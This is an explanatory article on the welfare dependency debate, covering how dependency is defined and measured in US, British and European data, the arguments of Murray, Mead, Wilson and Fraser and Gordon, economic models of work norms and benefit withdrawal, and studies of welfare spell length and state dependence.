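# Welfare dependency: the debate and the evidence on dependency traps

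## What "welfare dependency" means and how the dispute arose

Welfare dependency is long or repeated reliance on welfare as a main source of income. Welfare here refers to means-tested support for working-age people and families. Governments pay it only to those whose income and savings fall below a set limit, and usually pay less as a recipient earns more. This definition excludes old-age pensions and disability insurance, which people qualify for through a record of work.

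Critics have argued for about two centuries that living on such support weakens the will and the ability to live without it, and that parents pass this weakness on to their children. Their opponents answer that poverty, poor health and scarce jobs drive people to claim and keep them claiming. The definition above is neutral, but everyday usage tends not to be. Arthur (2021), in *Welfare dependency*, a history of the idea for Australia's parliamentary library, quotes the American scholars David Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane as saying that some writers mean only long-term receipt, while others reserve the word for people who could provide for themselves and don't.

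### Counting the dependent

In the United States the phrase has an official meaning. In 1994 Congress ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to report each year on "welfare dependence", and in 1997 an advisory board proposed counting a family as dependent if more than half of its income over a year comes from cash welfare, food assistance or Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a payment to poor people who are old or disabled. By that test, 3.7 percent of Americans, or 12.2 million people, were dependent in 2023, according to HHS's *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors* (2026). In an average month, 14.0 percent of the population received benefits from at least one of the three programmes. Over the year, 20.9 percent received benefits or lived with a relative who did.

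Measuring dependency over several years gives a different picture. HHS (2002) looked at people who had received AFDC, the main US cash welfare programme for families until 1996, at some point in the ten years ending in 1996. About 47 percent of them were not dependent in any year, 40 percent were dependent in one to five years, and 14 percent in six or more. That last group made up 1.7 percent of the whole population. People can therefore make dependency look widespread by quoting the fifth of Americans who receive some assistance, or rare by quoting the 1.7 percent. HHS (2004) treated dependence, like poverty, as a matter of degree and duration, which seems sensible.

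Even the 3.7 percent figure is a poor measure of what critics mean by dependency. It counts SSI, which goes to many people who are not expected to work. The advisory board had also wanted to exclude welfare tied to work activities, but the available data do not separate that money from the rest (HHS 2003). Many recipients also have ties to work, since 59.0 percent of people on food assistance in 2023 lived in families where somebody was working or looking for work.

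Charles Murray, the policy researcher whose book *Losing Ground* (1984) set the terms of the modern debate, instead counted the "latent poor", meaning everyone who would fall below the poverty line without government payments. Murray (1984), in *The War on Poverty*, a condensation of the book, reported that they made up about a third of the population in 1950, 18 percent in 1968 and 22 percent in 1980. Murray (1986), in *Losing Ground Two Years Later*, called dependency "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight". By this definition, a full-time worker in a subsidised flat may be dependent, while a paralysed man living on a disability cheque is not. The definition has some merit, since income shares cannot show whether a person has lost heart, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute, because a falling count is no longer evidence against it. Murray's remedy was to have ethnologists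 spend several hours with each of a hundred people who had depended on welfare in 1970, and to compare those accounts with the survey data on the same families.

### Two traps that look alike

A woman with a bad back has lived on welfare for eight years in a town whose mill has closed. Her file doesn't show whether she is in a welfare trap or a poverty trap. She is in a welfare trap if receiving welfare has itself kept her where she is, and without it she would by now have moved away, retrained or taken a desk job she disliked. She is in a poverty trap if her back and the mill's closure would have kept her out of work anyway, and without welfare she would also have been hungrier and behind on the rent.

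When the daughter of a welfare recipient later claims welfare herself, she may have learned from her mother that welfare is how one lives, or she may simply have grown up poor in a town with few jobs. *The intergenerational correlation in AFDC participation* (Levine and Zimmerman, 1996) explains why the second possibility is so hard to rule out. Parents' and children's earnings are highly correlated, so anything that goes with low income, including welfare, will recur across generations even if no child learns it from a parent.

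Comparing the woman with a neighbour who never claimed would mix the effects of welfare with differences that existed beforehand, such as the neighbour's sound back and driving licence. This problem is called selection, and it arises because recipients differed from non-recipients before they received anything. Researchers can adjust for the differences their data record, such as age and schooling, but surveys seldom record pain, a violent partner or a talent for interviews. Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2021), in *Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence*, add that mothers and daughters may share abilities that no survey measures, and that many respondents deny receiving welfare they did receive, which distorts the comparison further.

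### Four claims under one name

The quarrel over dependency bundles together four claims, and people regularly offer evidence for one of them as if it settled another.

In its narrowest meaning, welfare dependency is what economists call state dependence, where receiving welfare in the past makes a person more likely to receive it now, other circumstances being equal. Suppose two people have the same health, skills and local job opportunities, but only one received welfare last year, by chance. If the claim is right, that person is more likely to receive it this year as a result. The claim fails if the link between past and present receipt disappears once researchers account for lasting differences between people. Evidence for the claim would not identify the cause, because deteriorating skills, wary employers and low morale could each produce the same pattern.

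The claim that welfare weakens work norms and self-reliance is about what people think and feel, so a drop in working hours cannot establish it. If a benefit shrinks by a dollar for every dollar earned, even a person with a strong work ethic gains no money by taking a job. Better evidence would be a change in attitudes, or in persistence at looking for work, that begins after people start receiving welfare, does not appear in similar people who receive none, and continues after the financial terms change. Finding that recipients share everyone else's expectations about work and take jobs promptly once jobs pay would count against the claim.

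Parents are also said to pass welfare dependency on to their children. One way to test this is to compare equally poor families, some of whom received welfare and some of whom did not because of a quirk in the rules or an official's decision. If the recipients' children claim more as adults, their parents' receipt of welfare had some effect, though the children may only have learned how to fill in the form. If they don't, the poverty the families shared explains why welfare use runs in families. Hartley and colleagues point to a further test. If poverty alone links the generations, a welfare reform should not break the link unless it also makes the young less poor. That test needs care, because a reform that shuts people out of a programme will reduce the number of mothers and daughters on it, whatever the cause of the link.

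The claim that matters most for policy is that withdrawing support restores self-reliance. A fall in the number of recipients is not evidence for this, because ending payments ends receipt by definition. The claim holds only if people who lose support replace it with earnings and keep earning. It fails if they end up poorer, move to another programme or rely on relatives. It is also more independent of the other three claims than either side tends to admit. People might go to work when payments stop because they need to eat, even if welfare never changed their attitudes. Welfare might also have done harm that removing it cannot undo, for example if someone lost skills during eight years without work.

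### From pauperism to AFDC

Nineteenth-century reformers in Britain and America made most of these claims about what they called pauperism. Arthur's history gives many examples, including the English editor John St Loe Strachey, who in 1906 compared character to a muscle that degenerates when a surgeon binds it up too well. Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1935 that relief was "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit". That same year, his administration created the programme that later became Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC).

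Roosevelt was less inconsistent than that sounds. He was speaking of people who ought to be working, and officials did not include mothers in that group. His labour secretary, Frances Perkins, classed a mother with a large family as unemployable because her children would have to go to an orphanage if she took a job. After the 1960s, as more mothers went out to work, the exemption lost support and the old suspicion of relief spread to mothers who received it.

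AFDC was a joint federal and state programme. As Hartley and colleagues describe it, a family with children under 18 had to pass tests of its income, savings and car's value. Each state set its own maximum benefit and income limits, and the federal government matched what the state spent. The rules kept out most two-parent families, so single mothers headed more than 90 percent of cases. Above all, AFDC was an entitlement, so a family had a right to the money for as long as it met the conditions.

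### Murray, Mead and Wilson

Murray's argument starts from a puzzle in the statistics. The share of Americans in poverty fell from about 30 percent in 1950 to 13 percent in 1968. It was also 13 percent in 1980, even though federal social-welfare spending had quadrupled in real terms over those twelve years. Meanwhile black men, especially young black men, were leaving the labour force, and their participation fell fastest between 1965 and 1969, when unemployment was very low.

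He argues that government had changed the rules. He imagines a young couple, Harold and Phyllis, just out of school, with no money and a baby on the way. In 1960 Phyllis could draw $23 a week from AFDC, but she would lose a dollar of it for each dollar she earned, and all of it if Harold lived with her. Harold could earn $40 a week working the presses at a dry cleaner's. The job is bad, but he takes it because nothing else will support the three of them. By 1970 officials had relaxed the conditions for benefits, and the Supreme Court had struck down the ban on having a man in the house. The same couple, no lazier than before, now had good short-term reasons to turn down the job and not to marry.

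This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on bad character, and Murray says outright that it doesn't require a change in the work ethic. In his account, ordinary people take the better deal available and suffer later because they have no work history to build on. He called his boldest conclusion a thought experiment. The Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin quotes him proposing to scrap the whole federal system of welfare and income support for people of working age, including food stamps and unemployment insurance.

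The New York Review of Books called the book the most persuasive statement yet of a new variation on Social Darwinism. But the book's evidence is weaker than its story suggests. The spending that quadrupled included pensions, Medicare and education, which have little bearing on whether Harold takes the job. The official poverty rate also leaves out food stamps, medical care and housing aid. Murray himself reports an estimate that counts them and corrects for taxes and unreported income, which lowers the 1979 rate from 13 percent to about 6 percent. So the money did relieve poverty, whatever its effect on how many people needed help. Murray also had very little evidence that benefits paid to mothers led men not to work. In 1986 he complained that the best recent survey of jobless inner-city youth had no questions about whether the young men had children or lived with a woman.

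Lawrence Mead, a political scientist, argued in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) that welfare did harm mainly by asking nothing in return, rather than by what it paid. In his view, most citizens accept work as a duty, much as they accept paying taxes, and a government that excuses the poor from it treats them as less than full citizens. Mead did not see the poor as calculating, like Harold. On Arthur's reading of his work as a whole, he believed they held conventional values but felt unable to live by them, and did not act even when opportunities came. He thought better incentives would not change this, so he wanted to keep the support and enforce work as a condition of it. Murray predicted in 1986 that evaluations of such work programmes would find almost no change, and that recipients would learn mainly how to beat the system.

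In *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), the sociologist William Julius Wilson attributed welfare dependency to the loss of jobs. Factories that had hired men with little schooling left the big northern cities, and the families who could afford to leave did so too. In the neighbourhoods that remained, few adults worked and few men earned enough to support a household, so mothers with neither a wage of their own nor a husband's turned to AFDC. Wilson accepted that habits had changed in these neighbourhoods, but he thought joblessness had caused the change and that the habits should fade if work returned.

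He and Murray disagree mainly about timing. A shortage of jobs could have led people to leave the labour force in the late 1960s, even though unemployment was only 3.6 percent in 1968, because the work some people had been doing can disappear during a national boom. Murray concedes one example, attributing the rise in unemployment among black teenagers in the late 1950s largely to the loss of farm jobs in the South.

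### A relation or a defect

All three men assumed that dependency was the right word. In 1994 the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon traced its history in *A Genealogy of Dependency*. They distinguish an economic meaning (relying on someone for subsistence), a legal one (having no separate legal standing, like a wife under old marriage law), a political one (subjection to a ruling power) and a moral or psychological one (weak will, neediness). In preindustrial English a dependent was anyone who lived by working for somebody else. Nearly everyone did, and it was no disgrace. Independence meant owning enough property to live without working.

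With industrial capitalism, working men claimed that wage labour made them independent, and people outside it, such as paupers, slaves and housewives, were regarded as dependent. Gradually the word came to describe a trait of theirs rather than their position. Charity reformers of the 1890s introduced "dependent" as a kinder term than "pauper", but it acquired the same stigma. The term is also used selectively, since hardly anyone calls retired people on Social Security dependent, though their money comes from the government too. Fraser and Gordon count both Wilson and Mead among those who still find something wrong with the behaviour of the poor, whatever they think causes it.

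This history of the word is persuasive, and it gives good reason to distrust any study that treats receiving welfare as proof of a personal failing. The two offer no causal analysis of whether receiving welfare changes people, though they allow that such a stigmatised programme may well demoralise them. They also cite the welfare-rights lawyer Edward Sparer, who argued that recipients really depended on the whim of the caseworker, and that the remedy was a firmer right to the money.

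### The rules after 1996

States asked for waivers from the rules of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) so they could impose work requirements, cut payments to people who did not comply, cap benefits for larger families and set time limits. By 1996, 43 states had waivers. Hartley and colleagues note that the time limits were also meant to shorten children's exposure to welfare.

The 1996 welfare reform act wrote this approach into federal law and replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Each state now receives a fixed grant, which Congress has not adjusted for inflation, and sets most of the rules itself. No family has a right to the money. States must move recipients who are able to work into work activities and meet minimum participation rates. Federal funds can support most families for no more than five years over a lifetime. States may set shorter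 limits, and Arizona cut its limit to one year in 2016.

TANF is now small, reaching 2.7 million people in an average month of 2024. SNAP, the monthly grocery benefit known as food stamps until 2008, reached 40.1 million in 2023. Disability support comes through SSI, which requires poverty but no work history, and disability insurance, which requires past contributions. European social assistance is generally a last-resort payment to poor households, with or without children. It seldom has a lifetime limit, so people can in principle receive it for decades.

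## Theories of how receiving welfare could lead to more of it

In *The origins of "dependency"*, a review for the US government, David Ellwood grouped explanations of how a year on welfare could make another more likely under choices, confidence and culture. People may stay on welfare because it is the best option open to them, because they have stopped believing they could leave, or because the people around them no longer expect them to. A government can change people's options in a single budget, but lost confidence or a changed culture may outlast the rules that caused them.

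### What a job is worth

The withdrawal rate is the amount of benefit a person loses for each extra unit of money they earn. Suppose a woman receives 900 a month when she isn't working, and the withdrawal rate is 80 percent. If she finds a part-time job that pays 600, her benefit falls by 480, to 420, and her total income rises by 120, to 1,020. If the job takes 100 hours a month, she gains 1.20 for each hour she works, and bus fares of 3 a day would use up about half of her monthly gain.

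Explanations based on incentives work best, in Ellwood's phrase, "when reasonable people face unreasonable choices". He gives the budget of a mother of two in Pennsylvania in January 1989, who had to pay for day care if she worked. At the minimum wage, she had about as much to spend as if she stayed at home. A job paying $10,000 a year left her only about $1,500 ahead, and she lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people. Like Murray's Harold, she could turn the job down without any change of character. Many people on benefits still keep little of what they earn. In Britain, people on universal credit, the main means-tested benefit for those of working age, often lose 64p of each extra pound they earn, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Universal credit review* (2026). Some lose more than a pound, because help with local tax shrinks separately as they earn.

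Lowering the withdrawal rate gives the woman more reason to earn more, but it weakens that incentive for many better-paid workers. At 80 percent, her benefit runs out when she earns 1,125 a month. At 40 percent it runs out at 2,250, so many better-paid workers now qualify for some benefit and lose part of each raise. Even a payment with no withdrawal would lead some people to work less, since they would need the wage less.

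Benefit withdrawal rates can keep people on welfare for years, but they do not produce state dependence, in which receiving welfare itself makes later receipt more likely. The financial gain from taking a job is the same in a claimant's first week as in her eighth year, and the same for a neighbour who qualifies but has never claimed. If withdrawal rates are all that keeps the claimant out of work, she should take a job soon after the government lets her keep most of her pay, provided one is available.

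### Time out of work

Long absence from work may also make a person worth less to employers. A bookkeeper who returns after eight years, for example, will find software she has never used. Letting her keep more of her benefits as she earns would not restore her skills, and she may need a year in a worse job to rebuild them. If this theory is right, wage offers should decline with time out of work.

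People who are out of work lose skills whether they live on welfare, a spouse's income or redundancy money. Welfare is therefore to blame for the loss only if it caused the time out of work. A benefit that people can draw while holding a job need not cause any loss of skills.

Employers may also treat a gap in someone's work record, or a history of claiming, as a sign of poor health or unreliability. An applicant with such a record would then get worse offers than an equally skilled applicant without one. The effect should be strongest where few people claim, because employers can infer little from a gap when many applicants have one, as in a town where the mill has just closed. Changing benefit rules would not remove the gap, but a few months in a job might lead employers to overlook it.

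People may also get used to having less. *To What Extent Do Disadvantaged Neighborhoods Mediate Social Assistance Dependency?* (2022), a Swedish study, describes earlier research on how people look for work while receiving unemployment insurance. They look hard at first, ease off once they have adjusted to the smaller income, and look hard again just before the payments end. The renewed effort is hard to explain if receiving benefits does lasting damage to people's will or ability to look for work.

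### Learning to claim

Much of the trouble of claiming welfare comes at the start, when an applicant has to find the office, gather documents, sit through an interview and get over the embarrassment. *The Marginal Labor Supply Disincentives of Welfare* (2022) treats these barriers as a fixed cost of joining a programme. American states once deliberately made applying harder. Federal rules limited their freedom to change AFDC benefits, so they demanded heavy paperwork and rejected people who filled it in wrongly.

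Someone who has claimed welfare before knows how to apply, so she should return to it faster after losing a job. Her daughter may also know how to apply. Application barriers meant to keep people off welfare may also discourage recipients from leaving, because someone offered six weeks' work has to consider repeating the whole application when the job ends.

Stigma, the shame or disapproval attached to receiving welfare, may also make people who start receiving it more likely to stay on it. *Welfare State Disincentives with Endogenous Habits and Norms* (Lindbeck, 1995) cites an econometric study by Moffitt suggesting that the stigma comes from being on welfare at all and doesn't grow with the size of the payment. If so, a person already on welfare has little further shame to fear from staying. But the evidence that stigma keeps people from claiming in the first place is thin. *Stigma and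 the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink et al., 2026) reports that few studies have isolated its effect, their results conflict, and researchers have no common way of measuring it.

Familiarity with claiming welfare would still matter if the government changed how quickly benefits fall as earnings rise. It would stop mattering only if the government closed the programme or changed how people apply. This familiarity is not obviously harmful, because a woman who has learned to claim money she is entitled to is less poor and no less able to work.

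### Learned helplessness

The psychologist Martin Seligman coined the term "learned helplessness" for the passivity of people who repeatedly find that nothing they do makes a difference. They stop trying, and may not start again even when they could succeed. Lindbeck applied the idea to welfare recipients who become "pacified" and lose the energy to look for jobs or improve their skills. His evidence was only casual, and it suggested that this was far more common in the former socialist countries than in Western Europe.

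Ellwood describes how a welfare office might make someone feel that she has no control over her life. Officials want to see rent cheques and earnings statements, ask where the child's father is, and call the mother in for repeated appointments. If she finds part-time work, she may gain no money, and the office asks for still more documents because cases with changing incomes are likely to produce errors. Some women get angry and leave welfare as soon as they can. Others do the minimum needed to keep receiving cheques. Some conclude that they have no control over their lives, and for them leaving gets harder the longer they stay. Lowering the withdrawal rate might do little for these women, who would first need some experience of success.

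In this theory, people become discouraged because they lack control, and the money itself need not do any harm. A reliable payment that comes with few questions might leave a recipient more confident than a smaller one she has to plead for each month. Ellwood observes that people have used such theories to argue both for giving recipients more freedom and for placing more obligations on them. Helplessness can also begin before the first claim, with a divorce, a violent partner or a string of failed job applications.

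Ellwood found surprisingly weak evidence that lost confidence explains long-term welfare use, but suspected that poor research methods were partly responsible. He may be right, but the theory is also hard to refute because it allows frustrated people to become either aggressive or passive. Ellwood also complained that small changes in its assumptions produce widely different predictions.

### When claiming becomes normal

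A work norm is a shared expectation that people who can support themselves by working should do so. *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) presents a mathematical model of how such a norm might collapse. Each person in the model chooses between working and living on government transfers, and votes on how large taxes and transfers should be. Those who live on transfers lose some self-respect, but they lose less when more people do the same.

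As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that everyone would gain materially from living on benefits, counting free time as well as money. These gains are spread evenly across people from 0.2 to 1. The harm to a claimant from disapproval equals twice the share of people who work. A person claims benefits if the gain is larger than the harm.

If everybody works, the burden of claiming benefits is 2, which is more than anybody would gain, so nobody claims. If everybody is on benefits, there is no burden, so everybody prefers to stay on them. Both situations are stable with the same people, wages and benefits.

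Now let x be the share of people on benefits, and let the loss from disapproval be 2(1 − x). As long as that loss lies between 0.2 and 1, the share of people whose gain exceeds it is (1 − 2(1 − x)) / 0.8. This equals x when x is about 83 percent, which is the tipping point. If 80 percent are on benefits, the loss is 0.4 and only 75 percent of people gain more than that, so some go back to work. The loss then rises to 0.5, only 62.5 percent gain more than that, and people keep going back to work until nobody claims. If 85 percent are on benefits, the share rises to 87.5 percent, then to about 94 percent, and then to 100 percent.

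Suppose the government makes benefits more generous, adding 0.2 to everybody's gain. The tipping point drops to 67 percent. If everyone is working at the time, nobody changes what they do, so the policy looks harmless. The return to work is just as abrupt. When everyone is on benefits, a cut that takes 0.1 off each person's gain has no effect, because even the person who gains least is still better off on benefits. A cut of 0.3 makes about an eighth of people better off working. Once they start working, disapproval returns and everyone else follows. A small benefit cut that fails to raise employment is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

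Critics of welfare have drawn on the 1999 model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites it to support the claim that using or misusing benefits erodes honesty, the work ethic and family values. But the economists assumed that the work norm weakens as more people claim benefits, and then worked out what would follow. The model is therefore not evidence that the norm does weaken in this way, or that any real country is near a tipping point. It also does not settle how generous benefits should be. *Endogenous social norms* (2009), another theoretical paper, finds that the norm is a reason to pay recipients more, to compensate them for shame, but also a reason to pay them less, because higher benefits risk weakening it.

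### Slow change, and what parents teach

Norms about work probably take years to shift. Lindbeck argued in 1995 that old habits keep people working long after the incentives have worsened, so politicians see few bad effects and raise benefits further. Then a deep recession puts so many people on benefits at once that the norm of working gives way quickly, which Lindbeck calls a "ketchup effect". Officials also become more lenient, since it is hard to cut off people who refuse to look for work when there is hardly any. Restoring the norm could take a long time and might require harsher cuts than would have been needed if benefits had been lower from the start.

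In the model in *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 2002), the stigma of claiming benefits depends on how many people claimed in the previous election period. In one example, people who look for work have a 20 percent risk of not finding any. Voters choose a benefit worth 63 percent of the wage, and about 21 percent of the population receive it. The risk then rises to 23 percent. Over a series of elections, the norm against claiming erodes, until 43 percent of people are on benefits and voters have cut the payment to 20 percent of the wage. When the risk falls back to 20 percent, the norm does not recover and the number of recipients stays high, which economists call hysteresis. Lindbeck and his colleagues chose the numbers, including a norm that is very sensitive to how many people claim, so the example shows only that a brief shock could have lasting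 effects.

Norms about work may change mainly as new generations grow up. In *Raising Children to Work Hard*, Lindbeck and Nyberg (2006) ask why parents would teach such norms. Loving parents cannot convincingly threaten to let a grown child go hungry, and a child who knows this may not try very hard. Parents can get around this problem by teaching the child to be ashamed of failure, because shame motivates the child even if the parents relent.

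In their model, a young person chooses p, the chance of succeeding in the labour market, and a higher p takes more effort. They settle on the p for which

ln(c₁/c₀) + s = q/(1 − p)

Here c₁ is what a young person can spend if they succeed, c₀ is what they can spend if they fail, s is the shame of failing, and q measures how hard it is to improve the odds. The left side is the reward for success, and the right side is the burden of slightly more effort. With q at 0.1 and no shame, someone who would have twice as much to spend after succeeding as after failing chooses an 86 percent chance of success. If their parents would make up much of the loss from failing, so that success leaves them with only a quarter more to spend, they choose 55 percent. If s were 0.47, they would choose 86 percent again.

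Parents in the model weigh the money they would save by making their children ashamed of failure against the suffering this shame can cause, since a child who tries hard and still fails is then both poor and humiliated. Generous public benefits shift part of the cost of failure to taxpayers, so well-off parents have less reason to instil the shame. Each family would still prefer other families to raise hard workers, because those workers pay the taxes that fund the benefits.

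The model only partly fits the usual story about welfare dependency. Critics of welfare mostly worry about the poorest families, but in the model the erosion of work norms begins in families that can afford to help their children. Parents who are too poor to rescue a child have no financial reason to instil shame about not working, with or without public benefits. Lindbeck and Nyberg accept that parents also teach their children to work for other reasons.

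They also point to Europe, where governments had finished most of their expansion of benefits by 1980, yet the share of working-age people receiving benefits in the European Union rose from 15 percent that year to 20 percent in 1999. In the United States, the share fell from about 15 to 14 percent. New Zealand introduced a benefit for lone parents in 1973, and the number of recipients grew for eighteen years. Slowly weakening norms would produce delays like these, but so would the slow spread of news about the benefits, a lasting loss of industrial jobs or a growing number of lone parents. Lindbeck and Nyberg also made what they call a crude first attempt to test their model, using surveys of what adults want children to learn.

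### Explanations without a welfare trap

Selection can make welfare look like a trap even when receiving it doesn't change anyone's chances of leaving. Imagine that 100 people start claiming in the same month. Fifty are healthy and have a car, and 20 percent of those still claiming leave each month. The other fifty are in poor health and have no car, and only 2 percent of those still claiming leave each month. At first, 11 percent of the whole group leave in a month. A year later, about 3 of the healthy people and 39 of the others are still claiming, and the monthly rate has dropped to about 3.4 percent. The rate fell because most of the healthy people had left, while each remaining person's chance of leaving stayed the same. Cutting benefits would not remove the health and transport problems that make it hard for the other 39 to leave.

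Wilson argued that a shortage of jobs could keep people on welfare even if they were all healthy and keen to work. Ellwood's account of this theory adds that when employed families moved away, young people lost the contacts who used to tell them about openings. If the theory is right, the number of people on welfare should follow local demand for workers, and recipients in a town with a new factory should take the work. Benefit cuts should make people poorer without putting many of them in jobs.

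Despite their different politics, Wilson and Lindbeck both describe a loss of jobs that pushes people on to benefits, after which their habits change. Wilson expected the habits to fade when work returned, whereas in Lindbeck's 2002 model they remain. Evidence from places where jobs disappeared and later came back could therefore help to decide between them. Neighbourhood culture can explain only part of welfare dependency, since Ellwood reports that fewer than 10 percent of American recipients lived in big-city ghettos.

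In another theory, welfare makes later self-reliance more likely. Money in childhood can pay for food, medical care and a settled home, and it may spare a family the worry of how to pay the rent. Children who have these things may grow up healthier and better educated, and so earn more. The economist Rema Hanna argues in Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Welfare Dependency* that families and their children do better the longer they receive stable and predictable support. If that is right, a benefit could lead a mother to work less now but make her daughter less likely to need welfare twenty years later, and a study that followed only the mother would miss the effect on her daughter. Natural experiments on children whose parents gained or lost support offer the best test.

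### What studies should find

Ellwood concluded that choices explained long-term welfare use better than confidence or culture did, but admitted that an economist would be most comfortable with that answer. Several of these theories could be true at once. A woman might stay on welfare at first because work doesn't pay, and later because her skills have faded. The table shows what each theory predicts if it is the main explanation.

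| Explanation | As time on welfare grows | When work pays more or benefits fall | Recipients' children as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| High withdrawal rate | Leaving gets no harder | People work more soon after the change | They respond to the rules they face themselves |
| Fading skills | Wage offers fall | People return to work slowly and for lower pay | Little direct effect |
| Employers' suspicion | Equally skilled applicants get fewer offers, especially where few people claim | Little changes until they have held a job for a while | Little direct effect |
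| Familiarity and less stigma | People who leave come back faster if they lose a job | People take work that pays, but claim again readily | They claim more often when they qualify, but work no less willingly |
| Weaker work norms | Disapproval of claiming fades, especially where many people claim | Small changes do little, and recovery may take years | They feel less shame and claim more, even at the same income |
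| Learned helplessness | Confidence falls and leaving gets harder | Many people miss the new opportunity | No clear prediction |
| Selection | The group's exit rate falls, but each person's chances stay the same | People with poor health or few skills still struggle to find work | They claim no more than children from equally disadvantaged families |
| Scarce jobs | Receipt rises and falls with local demand for workers | Cuts increase poverty more than employment | They claim less where jobs have returned |
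| Support in childhood | No prediction for the parents | Cuts reduce what the children later earn | They claim less if their parents received more |

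## How long people stay on welfare, and whether receipt prolongs itself

In 1983 Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood published the first comprehensive study of how long American families stay on welfare. They used a survey that had interviewed the same families every year since 1968, and they counted spells, or unbroken periods of receiving welfare. Most spells were short. *Welfare Spell Dynamics*, a chapter by ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, gives the figures from Bane and Ellwood's 1994 book *Welfare Realities*. About 49 percent of AFDC spells ended within two years, and 19 percent lasted eight years or more. Yet 56 percent of the families on the rolls at any one time were in a spell that would last at least eight years.

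Both findings can be true because long-stay families accumulate on the rolls. Suppose 100 families go on welfare every year, of whom 90 stay one year and 10 stay ten. After a decade the rolls contain 190 families, made up of that year's 90 short-stay families and 10 long-stay families from each of the ten years. The long-stay families are 10 percent of those who enter but 53 percent of the caseload. If every family gets the same amount each year, they also receive 53 percent of the money.

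Everyone on the rolls is therefore the right group to study when planning a budget, and new entrants are the right group when predicting what will happen to someone who applies. Duncan and Hoffman (1986), in *Welfare Dynamics and the Nature of Need*, think new entrants are also the right group for judging dependency, and they infer from the many short stays that any habit-forming effect of welfare must be fairly weak. That goes a little too far, since most stays would still be short if welfare trapped one family in five. Their criticism of Martin Anderson is stronger. He saw that benefits reached about a tenth of American households year after year and concluded that the system had created a caste of dependent people, but the share would be just as steady if every family left each year and another took its place.

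Counting single spells makes welfare look more temporary than it is, because many people come back. Bane and Ellwood estimated that about a third of all spells were followed by another. Adding up all the years a person spends on AFDC over a lifetime gives a considerably longer total.

| Years on AFDC | Share of new spells | Share of caseload, by length of spell | Share of first-time recipients, by lifetime total | Share of caseload, by lifetime total |
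|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 49% | 14% | 37% | 9% |
| 3–4 | 20% | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| 5–7 | 13% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| 8 or more | 19% | 56% | 29% | 66% |

These are yearly data, in which a single month of AFDC counts as a year. Monthly data from a survey of younger Americans, which ASPE also reports, show somewhat shorter stays. About 42 percent of recipients spent two years or less on AFDC in total, and 35 percent spent more than five. Figures for families currently on the rolls can make turnover look faster than it is, because they include only the time spent so far. In 1996 half the families on the rolls had been there for two years or less, but most of them were still partway through their stays. A family halfway through a four-year stay counts as a two-year case.

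Bane and Ellwood divided recipients into long-termers, short-termers and "cyclers", who go on and off so often that they may spend years on welfare without a single long spell. In *Experienced-Based Measures of Heterogeneity in the Welfare Caseload*, the economist Moffitt gives a simple explanation of cycling that doesn't require anyone's character to change. A woman's potential earnings fluctuate around a usual level. If that level is close to the point at which she is better off working than on welfare, ordinary fluctuations will move her on and off the rolls. If it is well above that point, she will go on welfare only after an unusually large fall in her potential earnings, and if it is well below, she will leave only after an unusually large rise.

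### Why falling exit rates prove little

Usually, the longer a family has been on welfare, the less likely it is to leave in the following month. Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop show this for California in *A Non-Experimental Analysis of “True” State Dependence in Monthly Welfare Participation Sequences*, and other researchers had found it elsewhere. A welfare trap would produce this pattern, but so would the sorting described earlier, in which the people best able to leave go first. If half of those who start on welfare have a 50 percent chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the overall exit rate falls from 30 percent in the first year to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third.

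A single group of identical people would also leave at rates of 30, then 24, then 19 percent if their skills faded at the right speed, so exit rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Statistical models of single spells can separate the two explanations only by assuming something about how much people differ. Chay and colleagues cite the economist James Heckman's conclusion that nobody can verify those assumptions and that they often determine the results.

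Recipients differ widely in how long they are likely to stay on welfare. According to ASPE, 63 percent of people who first went on AFDC with less than nine years of schooling could expect to spend at least five years on it in total, compared with 24 percent of those with twelve years or more. This is not quite clean evidence of sorting, in which people with better prospects leave first, because schooling may also affect how fast a person's skills fade.

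Cappellari and Jenkins (2009), in *The dynamics of social assistance benefit receipt in Britain*, report that the share of working-age adults on social assistance halved between 1993 and 2005, from about 12 percent to about 6. The caseload shrank because fewer people joined it, even though the share of recipients who left each year fell from around 40 percent to nearly 25 over roughly the same years. It seems more likely that this exit rate fell because the remaining recipients were increasingly people who found it hard to work than because welfare became more of a trap. Unemployment was falling at the time, and the government was making benefits harder to claim and work more rewarding. Between 1991 and 2005, the share of recipients with a health problem rose from 53 to 76 percent, compared with a rise from 50 to 59 percent among everyone else.

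### Separating past receipt from lasting differences

Progress on this question requires records that follow the same people on and off welfare. The standard model for such records, written here for one person, is

y(t) = 1 if γ·y(t−1) + β·x(t−1) + α + u(t) > 0, and y(t) = 0 otherwise

Here y(t) is 1 if the person receives welfare in period t and 0 if not. The person's recorded circumstances, such as age, schooling and number of children, are x(t−1), and β is their effects. α covers lasting traits that the data don't record, such as a bad back or a dislike of office work. Economists call differences in α between people unobserved heterogeneity. u(t) covers chance events in that period. State dependence is γ, the effect of having received welfare in the previous period.

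With data on enough periods, researchers can distinguish α from γ by the pattern of a person's welfare receipt. A high α produces many scattered periods on welfare, while a high γ makes those periods bunch together, however many there are. Since γ is hard to interpret, researchers usually predict each person's chance of receipt twice, once as if they had received welfare in the previous period and once as if they had not, and report the average difference.

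Controlling for people's recorded circumstances and the lasting differences between them usually makes the gap much smaller. In Turkey, about 80 percent of people who receive social assistance in one year receive it the next, compared with about 5 percent of those who do not, a gap of 75 percentage points. When Ayhan and Pelek (2015) controlled for these factors using survey data in *State Dependence in Welfare Benefits in a Non-Welfare Context*, the gap shrank to between 17 and 22 points. By their estimates, these factors account for roughly three-quarters of the raw gap.

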